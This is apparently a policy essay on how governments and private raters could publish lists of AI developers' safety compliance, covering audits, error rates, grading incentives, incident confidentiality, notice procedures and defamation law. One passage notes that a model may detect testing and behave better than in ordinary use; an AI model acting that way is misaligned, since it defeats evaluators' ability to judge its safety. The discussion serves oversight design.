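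The federal government has only a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is legally unenforceable. It therefore gives nobody a legal right to demand a particular auditor, a particular way of paying for the audit, or a published result.

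| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Reports went to the plant and the regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Yes, as a summary and a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified, so normally the company | The company may | No duty to publish |
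| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company may, at market rates | No duty to publish |
| Binghamton centre | New York State set up the centre | Donations and capital fund the centre; no rule reported for each evaluation | No rule reported |
| White House accord | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule |

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

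### Adapting the Gujarat design to AI

New York already bills large frontier developers for supervision. With a change in the law, the state could add the cost of audits to those bills and pay the auditors itself. It could then assign auditors at random from a panel of qualified firms.

Developers would probably object to showing their most valuable secrets to an outside auditor, and the objection would be reasonable, particularly if the auditor also works for a rival. The state could let a developer reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest, but not let it choose the replacement.

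Re-checks would need a different design because there are so few developers. If five developers were audited each year, re-checking a fifth of the audits would leave four unchecked. If each audit contained 50 findings, a second team could instead re-check ten from every audit, chosen at random after the auditor had submitted the report. The developer would have to keep the logs and the exact version of the model that the auditor examined, or the second team might be checking something different.

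### What the safety body's own tests can prove

A safety body that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on an auditor's honesty. It can test a released model as a paying customer, but it usually needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. If that cooperation is voluntary, the body may hesitate to publish a result that could lead the developer to withdraw access.

A fail is stronger evidence than a pass. Testers who get a model to carry out a prohibited attack have proved that it can, but if they don't succeed, someone more skilled or persistent still might. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts, at random. Testers who make 500 attempts have a 61% chance of seeing no failure, but a million attempts by customers would produce about 1,000 failures. Anyone who publishes a pass should therefore state how many attempts the testers made and how much time they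 had.

Tests can also overstate safety if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose, among other results, how the models they use internally score on tests for this ability.

Few publishers will be able to afford audits and tests for every term. A publisher with a small budget could read every developer's documents, ask about the gaps, and pay for audits and tests only on the terms where a false pass would be most dangerous. For example, it could accept a developer's word for the name of its safety officer, but pay to test whether the developer's model can break into a hospital's network.

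## Choosing what the list shows

After gathering its evidence, a publisher must decide how much of it to show readers. It could name only the developers that pass, only those that fail, or every developer it covers. It could also give grades, or publish totals without names. The choice also affects unnamed developers, because readers will draw conclusions about them.

Suppose 30 developers sell models in a country. A safety body has assessed 20 of them on one safety term and correctly found that 14 comply and six don't.

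| What the publisher shows | Names that readers see | What a missing name means |
|---|---|---|
| Only passes | 14 | The developer failed (6) or nobody assessed it (10) |
| Only failures | 6 | The developer passed (14) or nobody assessed it (10) |
| Everyone covered, with a verdict or "not shown" | 30 | The publisher thinks the term doesn't apply to the developer |
| Grades for those assessed | 20 | Nobody assessed the developer (10) |
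| Totals | 0 | Nothing, since every name is missing |

Of the 30 developers, 14 passed, six failed, and nobody has checked the other ten. A list of only the passes could lead buyers to avoid those ten along with the six that failed, while a list of only the failures could lead buyers to trust the same ten. If the publisher names all 30 and marks the ten "not shown", buyers have no reason to make either mistake.

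Naming only the developers that pass can still reveal which ones failed, even though the publisher never has to accuse anyone. If the safety body announces which 20 developers it assessed and then lists the 14 that passed, readers can work out which six failed.

### Lists of companies that made promises

Most current lists name companies that have agreed to something. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In September 2026 it showed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and a note underneath listed xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed. According to TechInformed, Meta had called the code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong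 path", while xAI criticized the chapters it rejected for "overreach".

A reader who cares about safety could easily misread this list. xAI is missing from the main list of names, although it has signed the same safety chapter as Google. That chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so readers may learn nothing about safety from seeing that a small firm signed every chapter. The Commission could prevent both misunderstandings by giving each chapter its own column.

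Meta and xAI still have to obey the AI Act, but they must find another way to show that they comply with the parts they didn't sign up to. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

A signature doesn't guarantee that a company meets its legal duties. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. They also graded five summaries from other developers. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and Swiss AI, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are all full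 signatories.

The current list also doesn't show which companies have left. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies at the start, so there has been a net loss of four or five, depending on whether that count included xAI. Accexible was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but not in September. It may have withdrawn, closed or stopped making models. Recording the dates when companies join and leave would at least show readers when the list had changed.

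The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a different kind of list in October 2026, after spending two years examining how developers use personal data to train models. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit to abide by*, the regulator's report named ten developers that had changed their practices or agreed to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The regulator is investigating X and xAI instead, which does not mean that either broke the law.

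| Developer | EU code of practice | UK Information Commissioner's report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | Made or promised changes |
| Mistral AI | Signed all three chapters | Not among the ten |
| Meta | Not signed | Made or promised changes |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Made or promised changes |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | Under investigation |

Readers cannot easily tell whether being among the ten reflects well or badly on a developer. Developers were included only if they had something to improve, so one with excellent practices could be missing. Readers also cannot tell what each developer did wrong, because the regulator described failings across the sector rather than company by company. National Law Review reports, for example, that many developers did not know well enough whether their training data contained personal information. A more useful table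 would give each developer's promised change, the deadline and whether the developer has made the change.

The Japanese Cabinet Office's draft *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency for the appropriate use* would create an even less demanding list. Companies that accept its principles would file a notice stating which ones they follow and explaining why they don't follow the rest. Officials would publish the companies' names with links to their statements, but wouldn't review what the notices contain. The list would therefore include both a company that follows every principle and one that explains why it doesn't follow several, and readers would have to open the links to tell them apart.

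### The companies that Brussels did not name

The Commission has been much more reluctant to name companies it has doubts about. In late August 2026 it used its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI for the first time, sending developers formal requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

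One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal talks with the Commission's AI Office. A company that ignores such a request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue.

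The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but it did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the letters were only requests for information and that talks with all the companies were continuing.

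There is good reason not to name the companies that the Commission asked about security, because a request does not mean that the Commission found a fault. A list of recipients would also have misled readers about the developers left off it, which might have had the same weaknesses. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

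Secrecy is harder to justify for the missing summaries, because anyone can look for a summary. The three names that Blankvoort and colleagues gave in March don't reveal who received a letter in August, since those companies could have published summaries or joined the talks in between. But the Commission could list every developer that owes a summary, with a link to it or the words "none found". Readers could then see which summaries the Commission hadn't found, without learning whom it had written to.

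The Commission did not stay silent for long about OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most readers would have guessed. By October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had reported that Brussels had asked both companies for information about attacks by their models. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or new ones.

### Whether Japan can name companies

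Japan's AI law is sometimes described as letting the government name offenders, which was the plan in January 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz* (2025) reported that month that the government would be able to investigate malicious uses of AI, give the businesses involved guidance, and then announce their names.

The Act that became law that June contains no explicit power to do this. In Japanese Law Translation's version, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which the misuse of AI infringes people's rights. The government must then give guidance, advice and information to developers, businesses and "other people", or take "other necessary measures".

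Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says this article allows the government to publish a violator's name when necessary. This reading is possible because "other people" could include the public. But the power would have to come from very general words, and the article doesn't say when the government may name a company or whether it must warn the company first. Australia's Modern Slavery Act specifies both.

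It is also unclear what a company would have to do to be a violator. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) notes that only one of the Act's 28 articles really addresses companies and that the Act has no penalties. That article mostly asks companies to make an effort, but it requires them to cooperate with government measures. The government promised in July 2026 to keep the law under review, so it could still add a clear power to name companies.

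### Totals without names

California will publish incident totals without names. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to Counsel Stack. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. CalMatters notes that the public won't learn which models were involved.

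Lawmakers can use a total to see whether incidents are becoming more common, as long as the definition of an incident and developers' diligence in reporting stay the same. A buyer can't use it to choose a supplier, because ten incidents could mean one each at ten developers or all ten at one. The total would be more informative if the office added how many developers reported an incident and the most that any one of them reported. Even then, the report may leave out the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident of 2026, because the office decided that it fell below the law's threshold.

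Readers of California's report, like those of New York's, may try to guess which developers had the incidents. A developer that had none could say so publicly. If several did, readers would infer that the incidents happened at the developers that stayed silent, much as buyers infer that sellers who don't disclose their goods' quality are selling low-quality goods.

### How often a list will be wrong

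The safety body in the opening example made no mistakes. Suppose instead that its check flags 80% of the developers that fail the term and clears 90% of those that meet it. Of the 20 developers the body assesses, 14 meet the term. On average, the check clears 12.6 of those 14 and wrongly flags 1.4. It flags 4.8 of the six that fail the term and wrongly clears 1.2.

The body will therefore name 6.2 developers as failing, on average, and 23% of those will actually meet the terms. It will clear 13.8, and 9% of those will actually fail. A publisher that looks only at the check's 90% success rate on compliant developers could underestimate how many of its accusations will be false.

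The same check becomes less fair as more developers comply. If 18 of the 20 complied, it would on average correctly identify 1.6 developers as failing and wrongly identify 1.8, so more than half of the developers named would have complied.

A "not shown" verdict can prevent many of these errors. For example, two teams could assess each developer independently, and the publisher could enter "not shown" whenever the teams disagree.

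| Verdict | One team | Two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 13.8, of which 1.2 are wrong (9%) | 11.6, of which 0.2 are wrong (2%) |
| Fail | 6.2, of which 1.4 are wrong (23%) | 4.0, of which 0.1 are wrong (4%) |
| Not shown | None | 4.4, of which 2.5 comply |

Using two teams instead of one reduces the share of editions in which the publisher falsely accuses at least one developer from about 77% to about 13%. But the publisher also names fewer of the six real failures, 3.8 instead of 4.8, and leaves 2.5 compliant developers without the pass they deserve. Real teams would make some of the same mistakes, especially if they relied on the same documents, so the reduction in false accusations would be smaller.

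In this example, "not shown" is weak evidence that a developer fails the term. About 43% of the developers with that verdict fail it, compared with 30% of all 20. A buyer who treated the verdict as a fail would still be wrong in most cases.

A publisher that can't afford to assess every developer twice could have the second team check only the developers that the first team failed. This takes about six extra assessments instead of 20 and prevents just as many false accusations, but it doesn't prevent false assurances.

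Combining many terms into one verdict makes it much more likely that a compliant developer will be wrongly failed. Suppose a developer must pass ten terms, and the check correctly passes compliant developers 90% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, a developer that meets all ten terms has only a 35% chance of passing overall. This is a strong reason to publish a verdict for each term.

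### Grades and pass marks

A publisher could list grades or exact scores instead of passes and fails. The added detail can discourage developers from taking part, even though it seems better for readers.

In *Coarse Grades* (2018), the economists Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen asked why certifiers often measure quality precisely but publish only a broad grade such as "pass". They showed that when firms choose whether to apply for certification, broad grades can leave the public better informed, because firms of middling quality become more willing to apply.

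Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Buyers pay $1,000 for each point they expect a developer to have, and an assessment costs the developer $40,000. If the publisher prints exact scores, only developers above 80 will apply. A developer with exactly 80 would get $80,000 from buyers if it applied, which leaves $40,000 after the assessment. It would get the same by not applying, because the developers that don't apply have scores from 0 to 80, with an average of 40.

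Now suppose the publisher prints only "pass" for scores of 50 or more. Developers that pass average 75, and silent ones average 25. A pass is therefore worth $50,000 more than silence, so every developer above 50 applies.

| What the publisher prints | Who applies | Buyers' average error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | The top 20% | 16 points |
| Pass for 50 or more | The top 50% | 12.5 points |

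Buyers lose detail about the best developers but learn something about many more of the others, and on balance their estimates improve. The pass mark works only if buyers already expect good developers to apply. If buyers assumed that silent developers were average, they would pay those developers $50,000, and a pass would add only $25,000, less than the assessment costs.

The advantage also disappears if assessment is cheap. If it cost $10,000, every developer scoring above 20 would apply for an exact score, and buyers' average error would fall to one point. And if a rater can judge developers without their permission, for example from public documents, a broad grade loses detail without bringing in more developers. Pass marks therefore make most sense for terms that can only be checked with access to a developer's confidential records or unreleased models, provided the developer can refuse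 that access.

A pass mark can also distort what developers do. In the example, a developer with 49 points would gain $10,000 from one more point, after paying for the assessment, while a developer with 99 could let its safeguards weaken until it scored 50 without losing anything. Developers' scores would probably cluster just above the mark, as restaurants' scores in Los Angeles did at 90.

Splitting the pass into an A for 75 or more and a B for 50 to 75 would give the best developers something to lose, but the B developers, whom the single pass mark had attracted, would stop applying. A B would be worth only $37,500 more than not being listed, which is less than the assessment costs. Publishing the scores behind each pass would also drive these developers away.

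A publisher could instead keep using a pass mark but raise it on a timetable it announces in advance. A developer that let its safeguards slip to 50 would fail the next time the mark went up. But if the mark rises too far, middling developers will again have no reason to apply.

### Naming and candour

Incident reports are a harder choice, because developers often know about an incident before anyone else does. If reporting an incident puts a developer's name on a public list, the developer has a reason not to report it.

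Suppose a developer thinks it has an 80% chance of hiding an incident. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so the expected fine for hiding it is $200,000. If being named would cost the developer $5 million in lost contracts, reporting the incident costs $5 million. Hiding it costs an average of $1.2 million, even if discovery would bring both the fine and the lost contracts, so a purely selfish developer would hide it.

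Aviation avoids this problem by keeping some reports confidential. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others tell NASA about mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, but this doesn't apply to crimes or accidents.

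A 1974 accident shows why other companies need such reports. A TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. TWA's pilots needed to know about the confusing approach, but not which airline had nearly crashed.

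Aviation does make some names public, though. Accident investigators name the airline, and the EU names the airlines it bans. Pilots and controllers may also report the same near miss separately, so an airline can't easily suppress it. But when an AI model misbehaves inside a company, its staff may be the only witnesses. A confidential channel for employees could partly make up for the lack of outside witnesses. The Commission has launched one for reporting suspected violations of the AI Act, according to Financial Express.

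Some evidence suggests that AI developers will report incidents despite the publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks before announcing them publicly, Financial Express reports. But the attacks had reached other companies' systems, so the news might have come out anyway. Both developers may be less open about an incident that no outsider could detect. CalMatters reports that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford group's study regularly reported incidents.

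Officials' reactions can also discourage candour. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The rule is sensible for dangerous products, but a developer could avoid it by describing its model as less dangerous.

A compliance list can keep most of the benefit of confidential reporting if the publisher separates incidents from breaches. The list would name developers that an investigation had found in breach of a safety term, those whose models had seriously harmed outsiders, and those that had hidden a reportable incident. It would describe promptly reported near misses so that other developers could fix the same weaknesses, but would not name the developers that reported them.

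In the example, this would make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it. Hiding an incident that would otherwise stay confidential would still cost $1.2 million on average, while reporting it might cost little more than staff time. If the publisher instead named every developer that reported an incident, the total cost of getting caught hiding one would have to reach $25 million before reporting became worthwhile.

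## Giving notice, correcting errors and staying within the law

Even a careful check will fail some developers that comply, and those developers will often be the first to spot the mistake. The publisher should therefore show each developer the verdict before anyone else sees it. But if the verdict is right, customers stay exposed while the publisher waits, so every step needs a deadline.

### From draft verdict to removal

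Suppose assessors conclude that a developer released a model without a required safeguard, and that this causes two leaks of customers' data a day. If customers would prevent half of those leaks once they knew, each day of delay in publishing the finding results in one avoidable leak.

| Days | Step | Avoidable leaks during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | The developer receives the draft verdict with the evidence, and replies | 14 |
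| 14 to 21 | A reviewer who took no part in the finding upholds it, changes it or enters "not shown" | 7 |
| 21 to 25 | The developer sees the final text and writes a short reply for readers | 4 |
| 25 | The publisher posts the verdict, the reviewer's reasons and the reply together | None |

The developer needs the evidence itself because a summary may hide a mistake, such as the assessors testing last month's version of the model. The reviewer has to be someone who didn't work on the original assessment, because people tend to defend their own findings. A small rater could borrow a reviewer from another safety body. If the developer doesn't reply by the deadline on day 14, the procedure continues and the entry records the lack of a reply.

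The reply matters most when the two sides interpret the same promise differently, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because readers can compare the two interpretations.

A developer might add the missing safeguard on day 5 of the wait, much as Slovenian businesses paid off some of their tax debts once they knew the government would name them. The publisher should still post the failure, along with the date of the fix. Otherwise, developers could leave out safeguards until a letter arrived.

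After publication, anyone should be able to report an error, and the reviewer should rule on each report within a week. Each correction should include the date, the old wording and the new wording. The publisher should send it to everyone who subscribes to the list, because a purchasing officer who has already dropped a developer from a shortlist is unlikely to check the entry again.

When a developer reports a fix, the publisher should reassess the developer within 30 days. A slow reassessment costs the developer sales and gives others less reason to fix their own failures quickly. If the developer passes, the publisher should change the verdict that day but keep the old failure in a dated history, because insurers and courts may need it. The publisher should remove the failure from the history after, say, three years.

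This timetable is too slow for a danger that could kill people. In that case, the publisher should warn users about the product within a day or two and publish its verdict on the developer's conduct on the normal timetable.

### Section 6(b) and the Peloton treadmill

American product safety law already requires something similar. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, may publish about a maker that readers could easily identify. Under U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, CPSC must normally give the maker a summary of the information at least 15 days before publishing it and a reasonable chance to comment. CPSC must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair, and it must include the maker's comments if the maker asks.

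If the maker calls a document inaccurate and CPSC disagrees, CPSC must give at least five more days' notice, during which the maker can ask a federal court to block publication. CPSC can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it. It can skip both periods if it has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule.

CPSC's duty to notify a maker before publishing depends on what it wants to publish. Consumers' reports of harm on its public database, SaferProducts.gov, are exempt. CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023) explains that the agency could announce, without notice, that the database had received 15 reports about a named maker's lamp. If it also warned people to stop using the lamp, it would have to notify the maker first.

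Peloton's Tread+ treadmill could pull children, pets and objects underneath it. Peloton began receiving reports of these incidents in December 2018 but did not immediately alert CPSC, according to Consumer Reports. CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023) says the agency had to issue a subpoena to get some consumers' contact details. On 17 April 2021, CPSC told people to stop using the machine, although Peloton had not agreed to a recall. CPSC included Peloton's rebuttal in the warning and said section 6(b) required this, according to Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices Is at Core of CPSC's Peloton* (2021). The recall came on 5 May, after more than 70 incidents and a child's death, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmill After Child's Death and Over 70 Incidents* (2021).

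CPSC's acting chairman called section 6(b) a "gag order". In a statement on the recall, CPSC complained that it often had to negotiate with companies for weeks before it could warn anyone, and that no other federal health and safety agency faced this restriction. Public Citizen's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) had already argued that companies use the section to delay safety information rather than to correct errors. A bill to repeal the section followed in April 2021, according to the *Blumenthal statement on the recall of Peloton's Tread treadmill*, but CPSC was still working under it in 2023. Trade associations had objected even to CPSC's plans to loosen its own rules on the section, predicting that the agency would release inaccurate or misleading information and that companies would cooperate less.

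The Peloton case only partly supports the critics. More than two years passed between the first reports and the warning, but section 6(b) can explain only a small part of that delay, because CPSC can't negotiate over a danger it hasn't heard about. Product Safety Letter points out that some of the information was also public before the warning, through SaferProducts.gov, the press and an 18 March statement by Peloton's chief executive. Peloton later agreed to pay $19,065,000 over reporting late and distributing 38 recalled treadmills, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay 19 Million Civil Penalty*.

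The notice periods in section 6(b) add up to 20 days, less than the 25 in the sample timetable. The bigger problem is that a maker can drag out the argument over wording while threatening to sue. An AI safety body should let developers comment on the wording but keep the final decision, and disagreement should not delay publication. It should also copy CPSC's duty to retract an error in a manner equivalent to the original announcement, so a footnote on a website would not be enough to correct an accusation made in a press release.

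### Naming firms before an investigation ends

The sample timetable starts when assessors have a draft verdict. In February 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, proposed naming firms earlier than that, while it was still investigating them. It would name a firm whenever this was in the public interest and give one business day's notice. Under a policy dating from 2001, it had named firms under investigation only in exceptional circumstances.

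The FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025) argues that more openness about investigations could help consumers protect themselves earlier, encourage witnesses to come forward, and let other firms correct similar faults without waiting for the case to end. Parliament could also see whether the FCA was acting. A parliamentary committee had recommended more openness after examining the British Steel Pension Scheme.

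Critics said that disclosing investigations early could unfairly tarnish firms, according to Accountancy Age's *FCA abandons plan to ‘name and shame’ more firms under investigation* (2025). Some investigations end without action, and customers who left a firm when the FCA announced an investigation may never hear that the investigation closed.

The FCA's *CP24/2, Part 2* (2024) offered concessions in November 2024. The FCA would give firms ten business days' notice, plus two more if it decided to go ahead, and would consider the impact on the firm. The industry still objected. A House of Lords committee found that the FCA had not made a convincing case, according to UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025). The FCA dropped the plan on 12 March 2025.

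The FCA cited a lack of broad consensus, but most responses to its consultation came from firms, their trade bodies and their advisers, who sent 104 of the 133 in the first round and 61 of the 65 in the second. Consumer and non-profit organisations sent only 12 in the first round. A safety body that consults AI developers about naming AI developers should expect the same imbalance, and should judge the arguments on their merits rather than by the number of responses on each side.

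Exceptional circumstances remain the main test for regulated firms. Since 3 June 2025, however, the FCA has also been able to do three other things:

- name those it suspects of unauthorised financial business, or of offences linked to unregulated activity, if this would warn consumers or help the investigation;
- confirm an investigation that the firm, an affiliate or a public body has already made public;
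- describe an investigation without naming anyone.

The FCA also considers the harm an announcement might do to the person or firm under investigation, according to Clyde & Co (2025).

Over 60% of the FCA's investigations into firms concern unregulated ones, so it gave up less than the headlines suggested. It has a good reason to treat unregulated firms differently. It can restrain a regulated firm in other ways while it investigates, but it has few or no tools to stop an unregulated one, so a public warning may be consumers' only protection.

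An AI safety body could adopt much the same rule and keep investigations off its list unless someone had already made them public, as California's attorney general did with his investigation of OpenAI. If an investigation closed without a finding, the body would announce that as prominently as it had announced the start. A body with no power to restrain a developer would have a stronger case for an early warning, but the warning should describe the danger without implying that the developer has failed a term.

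### Making a firm label itself

A legislature might try to avoid this work by ordering developers to publish verdicts on themselves. An American court rejected a similar arrangement for conflict minerals, which are gold, tin, tantalum and tungsten whose sale may fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Dodd-Frank Act required companies to investigate and report on the minerals in their products. Under the SEC's rule, some had to state on their websites that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

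A federal appeals court struck down that statement in 2014, and confirmed its decision by two votes to one in *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (Randolph and Srinivasan, 2015). The First Amendment protects companies from some compelled speech as well as from censorship. Judge Randolph, for the majority, held that the label conveyed moral responsibility for a war, unlike a plain fact such as a country of origin, and so forced a company "to confess blood on its hands" even if the company disagreed. The SEC also had no proof that the label would reduce the violence. Judge Srinivasan dissented, arguing that companies that sell securities already have to disclose many things about their products.

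The court suggested that the government could compile its own list from what companies reported. When a government publishes its own finding, the company doesn't have to endorse it and can publicly disagree. The majority accepted that making a company condemn itself may be more effective, but thought this made the requirement more constitutionally offensive.

Officials who publish their own findings also have to be able to support them. Congress told the Commerce Department to list all known facilities that process conflict minerals. The department listed facilities that process the four metals, but admitted it could not tell which ones helped finance the conflict. An AI safety body with no evidence of its own would likewise be unable to tell which developers met the safety terms.

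The ruling covered only the label, and the companies had not objected under the First Amendment to the rest of the report. A state would therefore probably be safer requiring a developer to publish the date and result of a test than requiring it to call itself "unsafe". Other courts may rule differently, since the majority acknowledged that federal appeals courts disagree about the lenient test for factual disclosures.

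A government that publishes its own list must still respect other rights. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had put a man on a flyer of "active shoplifters" although no court had convicted him. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not entitle him to a hearing for damage to his reputation alone. A developer that automatically lost government contracts because of a list would have a stronger claim, so a state that attaches a purchasing ban to its list should offer a hearing first.

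### Defamation and private raters

Private raters have less legal protection than government agencies when a company sues over a false statement. In the United States, a prominent AI developer would probably count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the rater knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. In England, a company must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The rater can then defend itself by showing that the statement was true, was honest opinion, or was published responsibly in the public interest.

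Small differences in wording can lead to long lawsuits. In 1970 the magazine Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander "about the room". Bose sued, and a judge found the statement false because the sound moved along the wall between the speakers. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine's publisher in 1984, 14 years after the article appeared, because there was too little evidence that it had knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood. Few small AI raters could afford such a long legal dispute. California and New York reduce this risk by letting defendants seek early dismissal of weak lawsuits over public issues and, in some cases, recover their legal costs.

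A rater can also protect itself by writing only what it can prove. "We found no published evaluation by 12 February" is much safer than "the developer hid its evaluation", which is a claim about motive. Adding "in our opinion" helps little if readers would still assume the rater had facts to support the accusation. The notice procedure shows the rater tried to check its facts. But if a developer replies with convincing evidence and the rater ignores it, that reply may become the best evidence that the rater was reckless.

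### What the law keeps confidential

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the information they obtain while doing so. The duty covers trade secrets, source code, security interests and the integrity of investigations. The Commission must respect trade secrets and confidential business information even when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk.

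This restricts the evidence officials can publish more than it restricts the conclusions they can reach. They can still record that a training-data summary is missing, for example, but a verdict based on documents the Commission obtained through a formal request is harder to explain in public. Such a verdict is still possible, and Mondaq expects officials to sometimes publicise enforcement measures against named developers.

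Under California's SB 53, public-records requests do not cover reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of the risks from internal use of models, or employees' reports of wrongdoing. The state must also restrict the internal-use assessments to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

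The exemption applies to the reports and doesn't make the events secret. For example, Hugging Face itself disclosed the July attack, so a private rater could list it without seeing anything OpenAI had sent to the state. A rater that discovers an incident could also report it to California, as any member of the public can, and, subject to the security precautions below, publish its own account.

A safety body that receives confidential reports should keep them in a separate file from its public evidence. If the public evidence is enough for the verdict, the body can cite that alone. If not, the reviewer should also read the confidential file, and the entry should state that part of the evidence is confidential so that readers can decide how much they trust the reviewer.

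### Publishing a failure without helping attackers

The publisher should withhold anything that would help someone repeat an attack, including the prompts that defeated a safeguard, the design of a monitoring system and the location of unreleased model weights. If the test concerned biological weapons, the publisher should also withhold any useful answers the model gave. Customers' data and the names of junior staff should be removed too.

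Readers don't need most of this. An entry could read: "The version tested on 3 March failed on safeguards against cyberattack requests. The developer is working on a fix. We will publish the method after the fix, unless doing so would still be dangerous." The entry should also tell customers what to do in the meantime, such as turning off the model's access to their internal network.

A "fail" published without details may still help attackers by showing them which of five developers to try first. If the weakness is easy to find and the developer can fix it quickly, the publisher could withhold the verdict for a short, fixed period. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A deadline is essential because attackers may find the weakness on their own, and a developer with unlimited time has little reason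 to hurry.

Waiting helps much less once people have downloaded the model, because the developer can't repair their copies. In that case, the publisher should warn users promptly and withhold the method, perhaps permanently.

Secrecy also makes it easier for the publisher to change its account later. To prevent this, the publisher can post a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day it publishes the verdict. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter produces a different code. When the publisher later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is the original. If a report is too dangerous ever to release, a second safety body could check the file in confidence.

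Developers will be tempted to describe embarrassing facts as security risks, so they should be able to propose redactions, but the reviewer should decide which to accept. The entry should give a general reason for each redaction.

### Political misuse

A government could use a list to punish a developer that criticised it or to protect one that supports it. Officials could investigate only the critic, or publish its failure just before it bids for a contract. They could also leave a finding against a supporter in draft for months, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice.

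Officials could also pressure the list's readers. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The same department now runs DIGIT and New York's register. The case shows why officials shouldn't privately urge banks or insurers to drop a developer they have listed, though it isn't evidence that DIGIT will misuse the register.

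Fixed deadlines guard well against favouritism, because officials can't speed up one verdict and delay another. The publisher should assess every covered developer on a term at about the same time and post finished verdicts on a set day. In the earlier example, posting them once a quarter would add about 45 days to the average wait, and so allow about 45 avoidable leaks. Posting them every Tuesday would add three or four days and still stop officials from choosing a convenient date.

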